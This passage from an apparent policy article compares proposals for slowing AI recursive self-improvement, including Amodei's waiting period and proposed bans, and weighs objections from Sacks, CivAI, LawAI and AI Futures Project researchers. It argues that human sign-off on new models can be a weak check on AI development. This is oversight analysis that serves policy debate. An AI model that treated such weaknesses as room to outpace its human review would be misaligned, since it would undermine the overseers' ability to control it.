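| *Pacing the Frontier* | Prepare tools for a slowdown | That very rapid automated progress is possible |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Cap capability until safeguards are ready | None, but superintelligence must be possible by some route |
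| Amodei's waiting period | Delay a new model's work on its successors | That self-improvement could outrun safety work, with or without an explosion |
| Khanna's ban on self-improvement, and the Future of Life Institute's limit | Restrict RSI until safeguards or research are ready | That RSI is dangerous enough to justify an open-ended restriction |
| A broad, permanent ban on RSI | End the use of AI to build better AI | That the danger outweighs everything the process could produce |

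Sceptics and believers might compromise on the proposals in the middle of the table. Even a speed-up that soon levelled off could leave safety researchers behind, so a sceptic has some reason to accept a waiting period. How long a wait to accept still depends on how likely an intelligence explosion is.

### Opposition to pacing

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies shape rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs that big laboratories with a single family of models can absorb. Sacks says the plan "does not work at all" for the large numbers of small custom models that businesses increasingly use.

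Sacks is right that a fixed compliance cost would weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance cost £10 million a year, a developer with £10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while one with £20 million would spend half. A revenue threshold like the ones in the Californian and New York laws would exempt the smaller company. Amodei's waiting period also applies only to frontier models, so it would barely affect a small model that sorts a firm's invoices. Sacks's objection is stronger against general rules on autonomy, which would apply to that invoicing model if it acted alone. Supporters of such rules therefore need to keep compliance cheap for small companies, for instance by requiring limits only on actions that could do serious damage.

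Sacks also objects to delay. In August he compared an earlier proposal for a federal testing body to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait in line for licences. He argued that models would queue for approval and China would win, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A developer nine months ahead of its rival could lose that lead after four 75-day waits if it made no progress during them and the rival never waited. The real loss would be smaller because the developer could continue research with its older model.

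Amodei shares the worry about China and rejects a pause partly because of it. He would combine domestic rules with strict export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and would block China's remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has been encouraging about a joint slowdown. Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

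Republican leaders would rather rely on the companies. Common Dreams reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, hopes any safeguards will be voluntary, and that Trump says the companies will police one another. Amodei answers that a single company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk. That is a strong reason for a law if the danger is as great as he thinks, but it persuades few people who doubt the danger. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the administration would veto anything they passed.

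Other critics think the plan is too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says the proposed waits would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. The table of waiting periods supports his claim if each round brings a large gain. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them, because the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. His evidence is a reason to watch what the company does in Congress, but it isn't an argument against the waiting period itself.

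Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, more fundamentally, that approving models case by case is bound to fail, since neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They argue that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. If they are right, a human sign-off in AI research would be as weak a check as that of a clerk who confirms every refused loan. A fixed wait would still slow the cycle, because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of the model, but a longer wait would not by itself help the reviewer decide whether to give approval.
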